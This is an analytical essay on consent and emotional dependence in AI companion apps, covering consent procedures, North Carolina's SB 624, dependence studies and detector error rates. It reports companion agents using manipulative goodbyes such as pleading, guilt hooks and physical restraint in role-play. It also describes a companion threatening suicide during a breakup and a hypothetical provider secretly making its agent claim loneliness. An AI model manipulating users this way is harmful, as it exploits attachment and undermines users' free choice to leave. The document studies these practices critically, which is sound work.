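The first objection applies as much to a fiancé as to an AI companion, except that the companion's provider may be withholding useful statistics. The last applies almost entirely to commercial products, because people rarely have to accept long written terms to start a friendship. The others apply to both people and companies, but usually more strongly to companies.

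This is partly because someone who makes another person fall in love may fall in love as well, and can be hurt, bored or left, which gives them some reason to be careful. The provider risks losing a subscription. It can also test two versions of a tender message on 100,000 people and keep the more effective one, which no human lover can do.

Money alone doesn't make the difference, because people also pay for human attention. Patients often become attached to their therapists, both sides know it may happen, and patients can still consent to therapy. But professional rules forbid therapists to start sexual relationships with current patients, even if the patient agrees. This is because the attachment gives the therapist power over the patient, and agreement obtained with that power is weak evidence of consent, even from a competent patient. The provider of an AI companion is in a similar position,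 though it may have done more than a therapist to encourage the attachment.

### Adults who want to take the risk

Suppose a provider is honest about all this, and a man of 50 wants the most affectionate agent on sale. He has thought about it and would rather be attached to a program than to nobody. Adults often take larger risks with their feelings. They move abroad for someone they met on holiday, go back to a former husband, or foster children they know they will have to give up.

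Stopping him for his own good would be paternalistic, which means interfering with a competent person's choice to benefit them. Farbod Akhlaghi, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere with others' "autonomous self-making" through transformative experiences. On this view, the possibility that a companion might change the man is a reason to leave him alone. Sotala (2023), in *In Defense of Chatbot Romance*, finds such relationships promising, though he understands the worry that people might neglect to look for a more fulfilling human romance. Even Mahari and Pataranutaporn say that whom or what people love is "none of the government's business".

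Rules for providers interfere with users' choices less than they seem to. A law that prevents a company from lying to a user protects his choice, because he chose the product as the company described it. A law that lets him leave without an argument protects his choice too. But a ban on very affectionate agents would take away something he knowingly wants. China's prohibition on inducing emotional dependence is paternalistic in this sense, because it makes no exception for willing adults. A paternalistic rule, such as a seat-belt law, may still be justified if it spares many people serious harm and burdens the rest little. The evidence on AI companions isn't yet strong enough to make that case for adults in general.

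Mahari and Pataranutaporn suggest, as a compromise, a policy that would let an agent become more charming or flirtatious as the user wishes, provided that the user shows no signs of isolation or addiction. This respects users' choices for as long as they seem well. But as Mahari and Pataranutaporn recognise, it requires someone to track users' states of mind accurately while protecting their privacy. It would also restrict the agent for the people who want it most, and some of them would reasonably question who had the authority to judge them unwell.

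Users' satisfaction afterwards cannot settle these disputes, because the relationship may have changed what they value. This objection applies equally to a provider that cites its contented customers and to a regulator who restricts AI companions and expects people to be grateful once they have grown used to the restrictions.

### Six months with one user

Joan, 52, has moved to a new town for work and knows nobody there. She downloads a companion app, accepts the terms unread and types for half an hour about her new manager. She knows the companion is an AI, and she wants somebody to talk to. She has agreed to the conversation and the message processing it requires. A notice has told her that some people become attached and find it hard to stop using the app, so she has also accepted that risk, at least in the way people accept the risks of skiing.

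By the third week, the user talks to the agent every night. It remembers her manager's name, and she looks forward to telling it about her day. She is becoming attached, though she didn't exactly choose to be. Her earlier agreement still covers this attachment, because she was warned about it and it arose from the sort of conversation she asked for.

In the second month, the provider finds that users return more often if the agent says it gets lonely, and it switches this on for everyone without telling Joan. On the first evening, she would have said that she didn't want a program working on her conscience. Tilton and Ichikawa argue in *Not What I Agreed To* that when deception makes sex nonconsensual, the person's consent may be perfectly valid but isn't consent to the act that took place. Likewise, Joan's agreement to a friendly listener was valid, but it doesn't cover an agent that says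 it gets lonely so that she will come back.

In the fourth month, the agent tells the user that it would love to hear her voice, and that calls cost another £15 a month. She agrees to pay. The provider doesn't have to rely on her original consent, because this is a new agreement. But it got that agreement by appealing to an attachment its own product had encouraged, much as a barman might sell a holiday flat to a customer he had got drunk. If the company had described the calls in an ordinary email and given her two weeks to think, she might still have paid, and there would be little reason to object.

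In the fifth month, Joan turns down two invitations from colleagues. If she was tired or prefers the agent, her choice raises no question of consent, because she doesn't need anyone's permission to stay at home. If she stayed in because the agent had said it got lonely, the undisclosed change in the second month has led her to miss an evening with people who might have become friends.

By the sixth month, she enjoys the conversations less but feels sick at the idea of deleting the app. She has begun to feel responsible for the agent, as Princeton CITP reports some Replika users did for theirs. Her regret doesn't make her first agreement invalid, since people can regret choices that were entirely their own, as Bromwich and Millum argue. But an ongoing relationship needs ongoing consent, and the provider can no longer take her nightly visits as evidence of it. If the provider has noticed the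 pattern, it ought to wait until she is between conversations and ask whether she still consents, in words that don't come from the agent.

Joan might instead say that the app is the best thing to have happened to her since the move. If the provider then tells her what the lonely remarks are for, she can consent to them from now on, but being happy about the past four months doesn't make them consensual. Bromwich and Millum hold that when someone else controlled a person's decision, the person's later approval doesn't make it any less controlled.

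### What consent can authorise

An adult can agree to an affectionate agent, to a fiction in which it has a childhood and a temper, and to influence that the provider has described honestly. They can also accept a real risk of becoming attached without knowing how it will feel. In that sense, a person can consent to a program built to encourage attachment, even though nobody consents to the attachment itself. This consent requires more than tapping a screen, but most people are able to give it.

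Users can't authorise methods that the provider hides from them, because they don't know what they would be permitting. An agreement made on the first evening also doesn't give the provider general permission to use the bond once it exists, whether to raise the price, collect secrets or make leaving harder. If the user agrees to such uses later, that agreement is weak because the provider obtains it partly through the bond. As with therapists, it is better to forbid some uses of attachment outright than to keep asking attached users for consent.

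Consent also leaves the provider's other duties in place. Joan accepted a risk, but she didn't agree that the company could ignore the signs once the risk had come true. Her consent also doesn't cover anyone else, such as her teenage nephew if he borrows the tablet and starts telling the agent about school.

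## Asking for consent and keeping it easy to withdraw

If tapping "agree" is poor evidence of consent, a provider needs to tell users what they are accepting, ask for consent at sensible moments and check that they understood. It also needs to let them leave, which is harder because the provider loses money when they do. In one audit of five popular companion apps, more than a third of the replies to a user's goodbye were manipulative.

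### What to ask, and when

A new user needs to know how often people find it hard to stop using the service, what it costs, and whether the agent itself will suggest purchases. The provider should say who can read the conversations and whether it trains models on them. It should also say that it may change or close the service, and what users could keep if it did.

Few people will take all this in the first time they use a platform. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of the terms and privacy policies of six romantic AI platforms, concludes that the platforms obtain consent before users become dependent, and that users effectively can't reverse it afterwards. It recommends work on consent mechanisms that take growing dependence into account. For example, a platform could ask for few permissions at first, then ask again whenever the user is about to permit something new.

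| When | What the provider asks about | If the user doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Talking to the agent, the risk of attachment, and who can read messages | No conversation starts |
| Switching on memory | Storing personal details, and how to delete them | Memory stays off |
| Switching on romance | A romantic agent, and what the provider knows about its effects | The agent stays friendly |
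| Buying an upgrade | The price, in an email and not from the agent | The provider charges nothing |
| After weeks of heavy use | Whether the user still wants the current settings | Notifications stop, but the agent stays the same |
| Before a change to the agent, price or data use | That change only | The old terms continue where possible |

If memory and romance are off by default, a user who wants them can turn them on with one tap, whereas having them on by default enrols everyone who doesn't notice the setting. In the British trial, memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the agent, which counts against the objection a provider might raise that an agent without memory makes a worse first impression.

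Doctors sometimes check understanding by asking patients to explain a procedure in their own words. An app could similarly ask, "If this company closed, what would happen to your companion?" or "How would you cancel?" The provider shouldn't ask "Do you understand?", because nearly everyone will say yes. A user who answers incorrectly should see the correct answer and try again, without losing access. If 40% of new users think the companion would survive the company's closure, the provider needs to rewrite the consent screen.

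### North Carolina's SB 624

The North Carolina General Assembly's SB 624, *AI Chatbots* (2025), would write a consent procedure into law. Providers would have to explain in under 300 words what a chatbot is, including that it can't feel love or lust, and state that it is not "human, human-like, or sentient".

Users would then take an active step, such as clicking an "I understand" button, and the provider would have to confirm that they understood. It couldn't use deceptive design to get this consent or combine it with its privacy policy. It would repeat the process at the start of every session and obtain new consent for any material change to its terms.

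Frei and Sparzynski think this would help users see how one-sided the relationship is and make unhealthy bonds less likely. The separate screen and the ban on deceptive design are good ideas. But the required statement explains what a chatbot is, which most users of companion apps already know, and leaves out that people become attached and that the company may close. It is also odd to make a provider deny that a program is "human-like" when the next line describes it as mimicking human conversation.

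The consent rule covers most commercial chatbots, not only companions, if their provider has annual revenue above $100,000 or more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States. On a plain reading, a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes through Mia, the shop's service bot, would first have to acknowledge that Mia can't feel lust.

Besides consent, the bill would require providers of chatbots designed for companionship to detect and prevent emotional dependence and to put users' wellbeing ahead of retaining them. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for at least $1,000. Users couldn't waive that right, so a provider couldn't cite their consent as a defense.

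SB 624 has made little progress. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives its last action as referral to the Senate's rules committee on 26 March 2025, and a year later Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) still described it as a proposal. Its sponsor, Senator Burgin, has since introduced a near copy, SB 963 (North Carolina General Assembly, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy*, 2026). SB 963 would take effect on 1 January 2027 and require consent at each new "interaction" instead of each "session", though neither bill defines these words. It was still in committee in late May 2026, according to BillTrack50.

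### A risk statement with numbers

A provider can use the British trial to say something more specific than "some people become attached". Kirk and colleagues counted people who came to like their agent less but were sadder to stop, a possible early sign of dependence. There were about 43 more such people per 1,000 users with relationship-seeking agents than with distant ones, or one extra for every 23 users. The difference was about 91 per 1,000, or one extra for every 11, when people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking agent were compared with people who discussed policy with a distant one.

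A companion app should use the larger figure, because its users mostly talk about personal matters. But a reader might take 91 in 1,000 to be the whole risk, when roughly 180 in 1,000 showed the pattern even in the comparison group. A fair statement gives both totals:

> Some people find it hard to stop using a companion like this one. In a four-week UK study, about 270 in 1,000 people who discussed personal matters with a friendly AI came to like it less but felt sadder each week when the chats ended. The figure was about 180 in 1,000 among people who discussed politics with a more distant AI. This pattern may be an early warning sign, but it is not an illness, and we don't know how many people go on to have serious problems. Your own risk may be higher or lower. You can leave at any time from the main menu.

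The pattern comes only from trends in people's ratings. The researchers didn't assess anyone for a disorder, so it isn't a diagnosis. A clinician would want to know whether someone had lost control of their use and whether it was damaging their health, work or relationships, and four weeks is a short time to judge that. Kirk and colleagues call for research on how clinical signs of dependence apply to AI.

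The numbers are also uncertain. The published significance levels imply ranges of very roughly 0 to 90 extra people per 1,000 for the smaller figure and 25 to 170 for the larger. Both figures compare one kind of agent with another, so they don't measure how much risk a user would avoid by not using AI at all. A provider with better data on its own users should use that data instead.

### What happens when users say goodbye

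Users need to be able to withdraw their consent, and the simplest way to do that is to stop talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that people said goodbye to a chatbot, instead of just closing it, in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest. A goodbye is therefore a sign to the app that an engaged user is about to leave.

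For their audit, the researchers had GPT-4o hold short conversations with six companion apps. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two researchers classified the replies. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, and would be 31.2% with it. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) that the number was much larger than the team had expected.

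The most common kind of these replies was mild, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. But even without that kind, about a quarter of the five apps' replies were manipulative. The audit can't show whether the providers asked for such replies or the models learned them in training.

To test whether the replies work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the audit, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these replies or a plainer neutral one, imagined receiving it from an app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

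The table gives the averages. The effect size, *d*, is the difference from the neutral reply, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Jessie's reply | Messages after goodbye | *d* for messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | – | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 1.31 | 98 | 43 |
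| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 0.61 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 0.67 | 55 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 0.53 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 0.43 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. After the hook, people sent nearly 16 times as many messages as after the neutral reply. (The paper's headline figure of 14 times apparently counts only the increase.) The difference was about three messages and 82 seconds, which is small unless it happens every night.

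Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, while the pushier replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hook worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. The hook explained 27% of the variation in how many messages people sent after saying goodbye. It raised curiosity by half a standard deviation or slightly more but did not change enjoyment.

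The ratings of the imagined app are the most worrying result. Pleading and restraint made people want to quit the app and warn others about it, but the hook did neither. The hook also holds people longest, so a provider that watches complaints and cancellations will learn to drop the pleading and keep the hook.

Guilt didn't explain any of the effects, but the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes and the researchers had told them to say goodbye. Guilt may take longer to develop. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that an agent which acts distressed draws on users' wish to care for others as well as their own attachment, so leaving becomes harder for two reasons.

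Accounts from longer relationships fit this. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. When one woman tried to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself. Another had decided to delete her app after an exam, but its farewell "made me second-guess everything". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examined 3,930 Reddit posts that a model had classified as relevant to teenagers, and found that knowing a companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt or a sense of obligation. Neither study can show how common such experiences are.

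### An easy exit

When a user says goodbye, the agent should say goodbye too. "Good night, and good luck with the interview" is warm enough. The reply shouldn't contain a question, a teaser or a claim to be hurt. If the goodbye suggests suicide, the agent should instead treat it as a crisis.

Cancelling a subscription should take one step, using a button in the main menu. A single "Are you sure?" is reasonable because people press buttons by accident, but users shouldn't have to discuss cancelling with the companion. Online dating, which also makes money from people's wish for a relationship, offers a precedent. Chen and Hiniker describe a Federal Trade Commission order that required Match Group to simplify cancellation, among other changes.

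Users should also be able to download their conversations and the agent's stored memories in a readable form, and to delete either. Someone who would lose two years of conversations by leaving isn't entirely free to leave. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend portable data and user-controlled memory, along with emotional support for people who want to stop. The provider should explain at the start that deleting a conversation from storage doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

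It is less clear whether deletion should be final. A grace period protects people who delete a companion in anger. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people reached closure more easily when they had ended the relationship themselves and the ending was clearly final. The provider can offer a pause and a permanent deletion as separate choices, and send no messages during a pause or after a deletion. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants logged in after several years, her companion told her it had missed her. "Welcome back" is enough when a user returns from a pause.

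### How the procedure fails

The most likely failure is that people accept without reading. A provider can detect this by timing them. The risk statement above takes about half a minute to read, so if the typical user accepts it in three seconds, hardly anyone has read it. The provider can also preselect romance "on" for one randomly chosen group of users and "off" for another. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second end up with romance on, most users are keeping the default without really making a decision.

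Asking for consent too often causes fatigue. Under SB 624, someone who opens an app five times a day would have to accept the statement 1,825 times a year. The statement is nearly 300 words long, so that adds up to about as much text as *War and Peace*. If users spend less time reading and answer fewer questions correctly with each repetition, the provider is asking too often. It should ask only about changes that matter, even though a regulator would find a fixed schedule easier to check.

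Providers can also use consent to protect themselves from liability. This is harder to measure, but one sign is that support staff answer complaints by quoting the agreement. Another is that the consent screen grows longer after every lawsuit while the product stays the same. An auditor could ask what the company has changed because of users' answers. If it has changed nothing, it is probably collecting consent for legal protection.

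### Practices that consent shouldn't permit

A better consent screen won't stop manipulative goodbyes. They work on people who have already decided to leave. These users don't enjoy the extra time, but they don't resent it enough to quit the app, so neither their choices nor competition between apps will reliably end the tactic. Users would lose very little from a ban, since anything the agent would have said can wait until the next day. Flourish's record in the audit suggests that companion apps can do without such goodbyes.

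The same reasoning supports banning a few other practices, whatever the user has agreed to:

- threatening self-harm or claiming distress to stop someone leaving
- selling upgrades in the companion's voice when a user is upset or saying goodbye
- telling users that their friends or family don't care about them
- making it harder to cancel than to sign up

A ban might block useful messages, since "one more thing" could be a reminder to take a pill. The rule can avoid this by letting the agent add only what the user has asked for or what safety requires.

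A more serious objection is that some adults want a possessive character. Some of the replies in the audit may have been in character, since four of the apps offer many characters to choose from. A woman who has chosen a jealous vampire may be delighted when he blocks the castle door, and the ban needn't prevent that, because she is leaving a room in the story and not the app. When she types that she is logging off, the vampire should let her go. She may think this spoils the scene, and if she has asked for a clingy goodbye, the rule overrides a choice she made knowingly. That is a real drawback, but a small one compared with letting every provider claim that its users had asked for the pleading.

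## Measuring dependence and wellbeing during use

Dependence makes people less likely to cancel, so a provider has to look for dependent users among the people who keep coming back, many of whom are simply happy customers.

### Why time spent is not enough

Suppose two people each talk to a companion app for 90 minutes a day. One is recovering from an operation, enjoys the conversations and will probably stop when she goes back to work. The other no longer likes the app much and has twice deleted it and reinstalled it the same night. Their usage logs look alike. A third person, who talks to it for ten minutes at bedtime but can't sleep without it, hardly shows up in the logs.

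Long hours are still a reason to ask questions. The four signs in the table say more about what the hours mean.

| Sign | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Ask how the user would feel after a week without the agent | People also miss useful tools |
| Displaced contact | Ask how much time the user spends with other people, and compare the answer with one from sign-up | The user may have moved house or fallen ill |
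| Failed attempts to cut down | Ask whether the user has tried to use the agent less, and count abandoned pauses | Someone who has never tried can't have failed |
| Liking falls while use rises | Compare monthly ratings with the usage log | The user may need the agent for work |

The last sign comes closest to dependence. Kirk and colleagues used a version of it in the British trial, but they measured sadness at stopping instead of rising use.

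Some researchers use signs of dependence taken from work on addiction. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists salience, when an activity dominates a person's thinking and behaviour; tolerance, when the person needs more of it for the same effect; and withdrawal, when stopping feels bad. A user might show tolerance by needing an hour of reassurance from an AI companion when ten minutes used to be enough.

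A survey that asks users only how disappointed they would be to lose a companion can miss their attachment to it. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than other favourite products, but not to be noticeably more disappointed at losing it. He also wants researchers to measure the wish for comfort separately from a feeling of responsibility for the agent, because users who stay for company when nobody else is awake need different help from those who feel it would be cruel to leave.

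### Scales and sample questions

Several teams use established questionnaires, some of which they have adapted to chatbots.

| Scale | What it measures | Sample item or content |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Feeling alone | "I am no longer close to anyone" |
| Social Health Scale | Belonging and satisfaction with relationships | "I feel I belong in my community" |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | General wellbeing | "I feel good most of the time" |
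| Lubben Social Network Scale | Contact with family and friends | How often and how well people connect |
| Affective Dependence Scale, craving questions | Emotional dependence | Distress at separation and a sense of needing the chatbot |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Compulsive use | Excessive use that damages other parts of life |

Loneliness and social contact need separate questions, because one person can feel lonely in a busy office and another can be content spending most days alone. An agent might make the first person feel better while the second sees even fewer people, and a single wellbeing score would not distinguish the two changes.

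Averages can hide a small group of users who become much more dependent. If 2% of users rose by two points on a five-point dependence scale and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.04 points. A provider should therefore report how many people got much worse, along with the average.

### What happens after minutes, weeks and a year

The most favorable evidence on AI companions comes from short studies. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes several experiments from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026). In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell about equally in the two groups that had a conversation and didn't fall in the others. In another, people who talked to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most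 days than people who hadn't been asked to.

De Freitas's summary is that the relief from loneliness recurs each day but doesn't build up. That relief is still worth having, but a provider can't tell from it whether someone will be less lonely months later.

Another experiment was less favourable to chatbots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, university students assigned to interact with another student became less lonely than those who interacted with a supportive chatbot, which did no better than writing a journal. De Freitas objects that the students in the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. Both differences could have affected the result, although the chance to meet is also something only people can offer.

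Three weeks of companion chatbot use may have almost no effect on average. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

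Participants with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact, good or bad, on their social lives. The researchers measured impact by how far each answer was from neutral, so someone who said the chats had greatly helped a friendship scored the same as someone who said they had greatly harmed one.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of ChatGPT, a four-week study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They asked participants to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and participants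 averaged 5.3 minutes.

On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. At average levels of use, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages faded as daily use increased.

People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer did worse on all four measures. One standard deviation more daily use went with a score about 0.10 points higher on the five-point dependence scale and 0.03 points higher on the four-point loneliness scale. These differences are small, and they don't show that longer use caused them, since the researchers didn't assign people to use the chatbot for longer. Participants who were having a bad month may have used it more because they had more to talk about.

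The effect of personal conversation depends on which outcome is measured. At average levels of use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. Yet *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) reports that, in the same trial, the personal-topic group's preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, while its preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were smaller among people who chose their topics and negligible among those who discussed impersonal ones. A user can therefore start choosing a chatbot over other people for personal conversations without craving it, and a provider that measures only craving would miss the change.

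Studies lasting a year give more reason to worry, but none randomly assigned people to use AI. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they tended to report more emotional isolation four months later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

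Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up more intense, companionable or confiding use reported lower wellbeing. In the researchers' model, spending less time with other people in person accounts for much of this link, but the effect through that path was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of chatbot engagement.

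The researchers also asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether people first talked to the chatbot more and then saw less of their friends, or fell out with friends first. Displacement is a plausible explanation, but a provider would need at least three surveys to see the order of events.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. Talking to a chatbot can comfort someone tonight but, repeated for a year, leave them with fewer people to call, so the findings of the 15-minute experiments and the year-long surveys could both be right.

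Tappin's main point is that whether talking to an agent helps people also depends on what they would have done otherwise. An hour with an agent may be better for a lonely man than an hour of YouTube but worse than an hour with his brother. The experiments that found less loneliness didn't compare the chatbot with time spent with friends or family. The relevant comparison for a provider is with whatever its users gave up to talk to the agent, and it can learn that only by asking them.

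A comparison group also matters because people's social lives change without AI. The Association for Psychological Science describes a reanalysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019. Without a comparison group, a provider whose users talked to others less over a year might blame its agent for a decline that began long before the agent existed.

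The studies also recruit different people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5% of those who finished had never used a companion app, while Zhang's team recruited people who had already used Character.AI for more than a month, which excluded anyone who had tried it and left within a week. Those who returned for the second Character.AI survey had started with lower wellbeing and lighter use than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment can't recover the missing answers.

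The same users can look better or worse off depending on how researchers classify their use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. They found that more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing, while using the chatbot for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described the relationship in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". A provider that only asks users to select a purpose will therefore miss most companionship use.

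That survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show which came first. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) gives one possible direction in its headline. The opposite fits the survey equally well, since people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbot. Folk and Dunn's results suggest that both may happen, with a lonely person turning to an agent and then becoming a little lonelier.

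Users can also feel cared for by an agent and still be lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. Those with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected within the relationship, but closeness was only weakly related to general loneliness. A provider that measures only whether its users feel cared for would therefore learn little about whether they are lonely.

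Providers could learn more about how use affects dependence and wellbeing than outside researchers can. They could pay a randomly chosen group of willing users to stop using the AI for a month, as researchers have done with social media, and compare them with users who continue. The volunteers would need support during the month, and the most dependent users would probably refuse, so the result would apply mainly to less dependent users.

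### How often an alarm would be right

A provider might train software to flag dependent users instead of waiting for surveys. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an app's 100,000 users are dependent, and that the software flags 80% of them but also 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Not dependent | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
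| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags, or about a quarter, are correct. The alarm catches four in five dependent users, but other users outnumber them by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among those other users produces many false flags.

The errors also accumulate. If the alarm ran every week and its errors fell at random, about 40% of the users who weren't dependent would receive at least one false flag within ten weeks. In practice, the same people, such as a night-shift nurse who always logs in at 4 a.m., would probably trigger it repeatedly.

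A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose every flagged user answers a short questionnaire that correctly identifies 80% of the dependent users and wrongly identifies 10% of the rest as dependent. That leaves 1,280 true alarms and 490 false ones, so 72% of the remaining flags are correct. But the two steps miss 720 of the 2,000 dependent users, up from 400 with the first step alone, and they miss more if people refuse to answer or play down the problem.

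### From a gentle question to limits on use

When three in four alarms are false, the first response should not harm someone who is fine. The app could show a short message outside the conversation: "You've been here more than usual this month. Is that how you'd like it to be?" The nurse can tap "yes" and carry on, and the provider shouldn't ask again the following week.

If the user says no, the app can offer to turn off notifications, set a daily limit or pause the account. It could also suggest using the agent in a way that helps the user reconnect with other people. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something irrelevant. The experiment didn't test a treatment for dependence, but offering to help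 a user rehearse a call to a sister seems at least as useful as telling them to socialize more.

Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more. But in their own study, among people who spent longer with the chatbot each day, those using the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those using text, which is a reason for caution. A companion that suddenly turned cold might also upset the user more than an honest question would, and the user wouldn't know why it had changed.

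Compulsory limits need much stronger evidence. If the provider locked every flagged user out after an hour, it would restrict 4,900 people by mistake to reach 1,600, and some of the 4,900 might have nobody else to talk to that night. A limit users choose themselves is easier to defend, especially if it takes a day to remove, because it holds them to a decision they made outside a conversation. In China, providers have a duty to act on signs of excessive dependence, so asking the user a question may not be enough.

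It makes sense to accept many more false alarms when detecting suicide risk than when detecting dependence, because missing one person could result in a death, while a false alarm might irritate someone for a minute. The provider should keep the two alarms separate so that being too attached to a companion doesn't trigger a crisis response.

The alarm also misses 400 dependent users, so all users, flagged or not, should have pauses, limits and a short self-test in the menu.

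### What providers report

The clearest published figure on emotional attachment comes from OpenAI. Platformer reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" in any given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was at least 1.2 million people.

The 1.2 million figure is a useful start, but it depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged just one user in 1,000 would produce about 800,000 false flags a week, two-thirds of the total. The illustrative alarm would be wrong far more often. If 0.15% of 100,000 users were dependent, it would catch 120 of them and wrongly flag almost 5,000 others, so about one flag in 43 would be right. The true number of attached users could also be higher than 1.2 million, because someone can be very attached without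 showing it in their messages that week.

According to Shi and colleagues, reports from the ChatGPT and Claude platforms put emotional support at about 3% of interactions. A joint summary by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reports that most conversations contained no signs of empathy, affection or support, and that even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group had a large share of emotional conversations. These figures are limited evidence about companion apps, which people use specifically for emotional conversations.

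The New York Times reports that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment before its work with MIT, and that one researcher likened the project to "going into the darkness". Other providers that have not studied attachment may know as little about it among their own users as OpenAI did.

OpenAI also publishes results about its models' behaviour, which are easy to mistake for results about users. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. An addendum to GPT-5's safety report adds a test for "emotional reliance", in which another model checks whether the replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence.

 

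A model could pass that test every time while some of its users became more dependent, because even reasonable replies can become someone's only conversation of the day. OpenAI also says its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations, which heavy users are likely to have most often.

Shi and colleagues want regulators to require independent audits of whether heavy use of AI for emotional support is associated with rising loneliness or less contact between people. These audits would also stop providers from improving their reported attachment figures by quietly changing how they define attachment.

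### Monitoring feelings without exposing secrets

Detecting dependence requires data about some of the most private things a person does, and better detection usually requires more of that data. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that current filters catch only some overtly harmful output and tend to miss early warning signs that develop over a conversation. OpenAI similarly notes that an ordinary-looking request can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. A provider that follows this reasoning will want to keep and analyse months of conversations.

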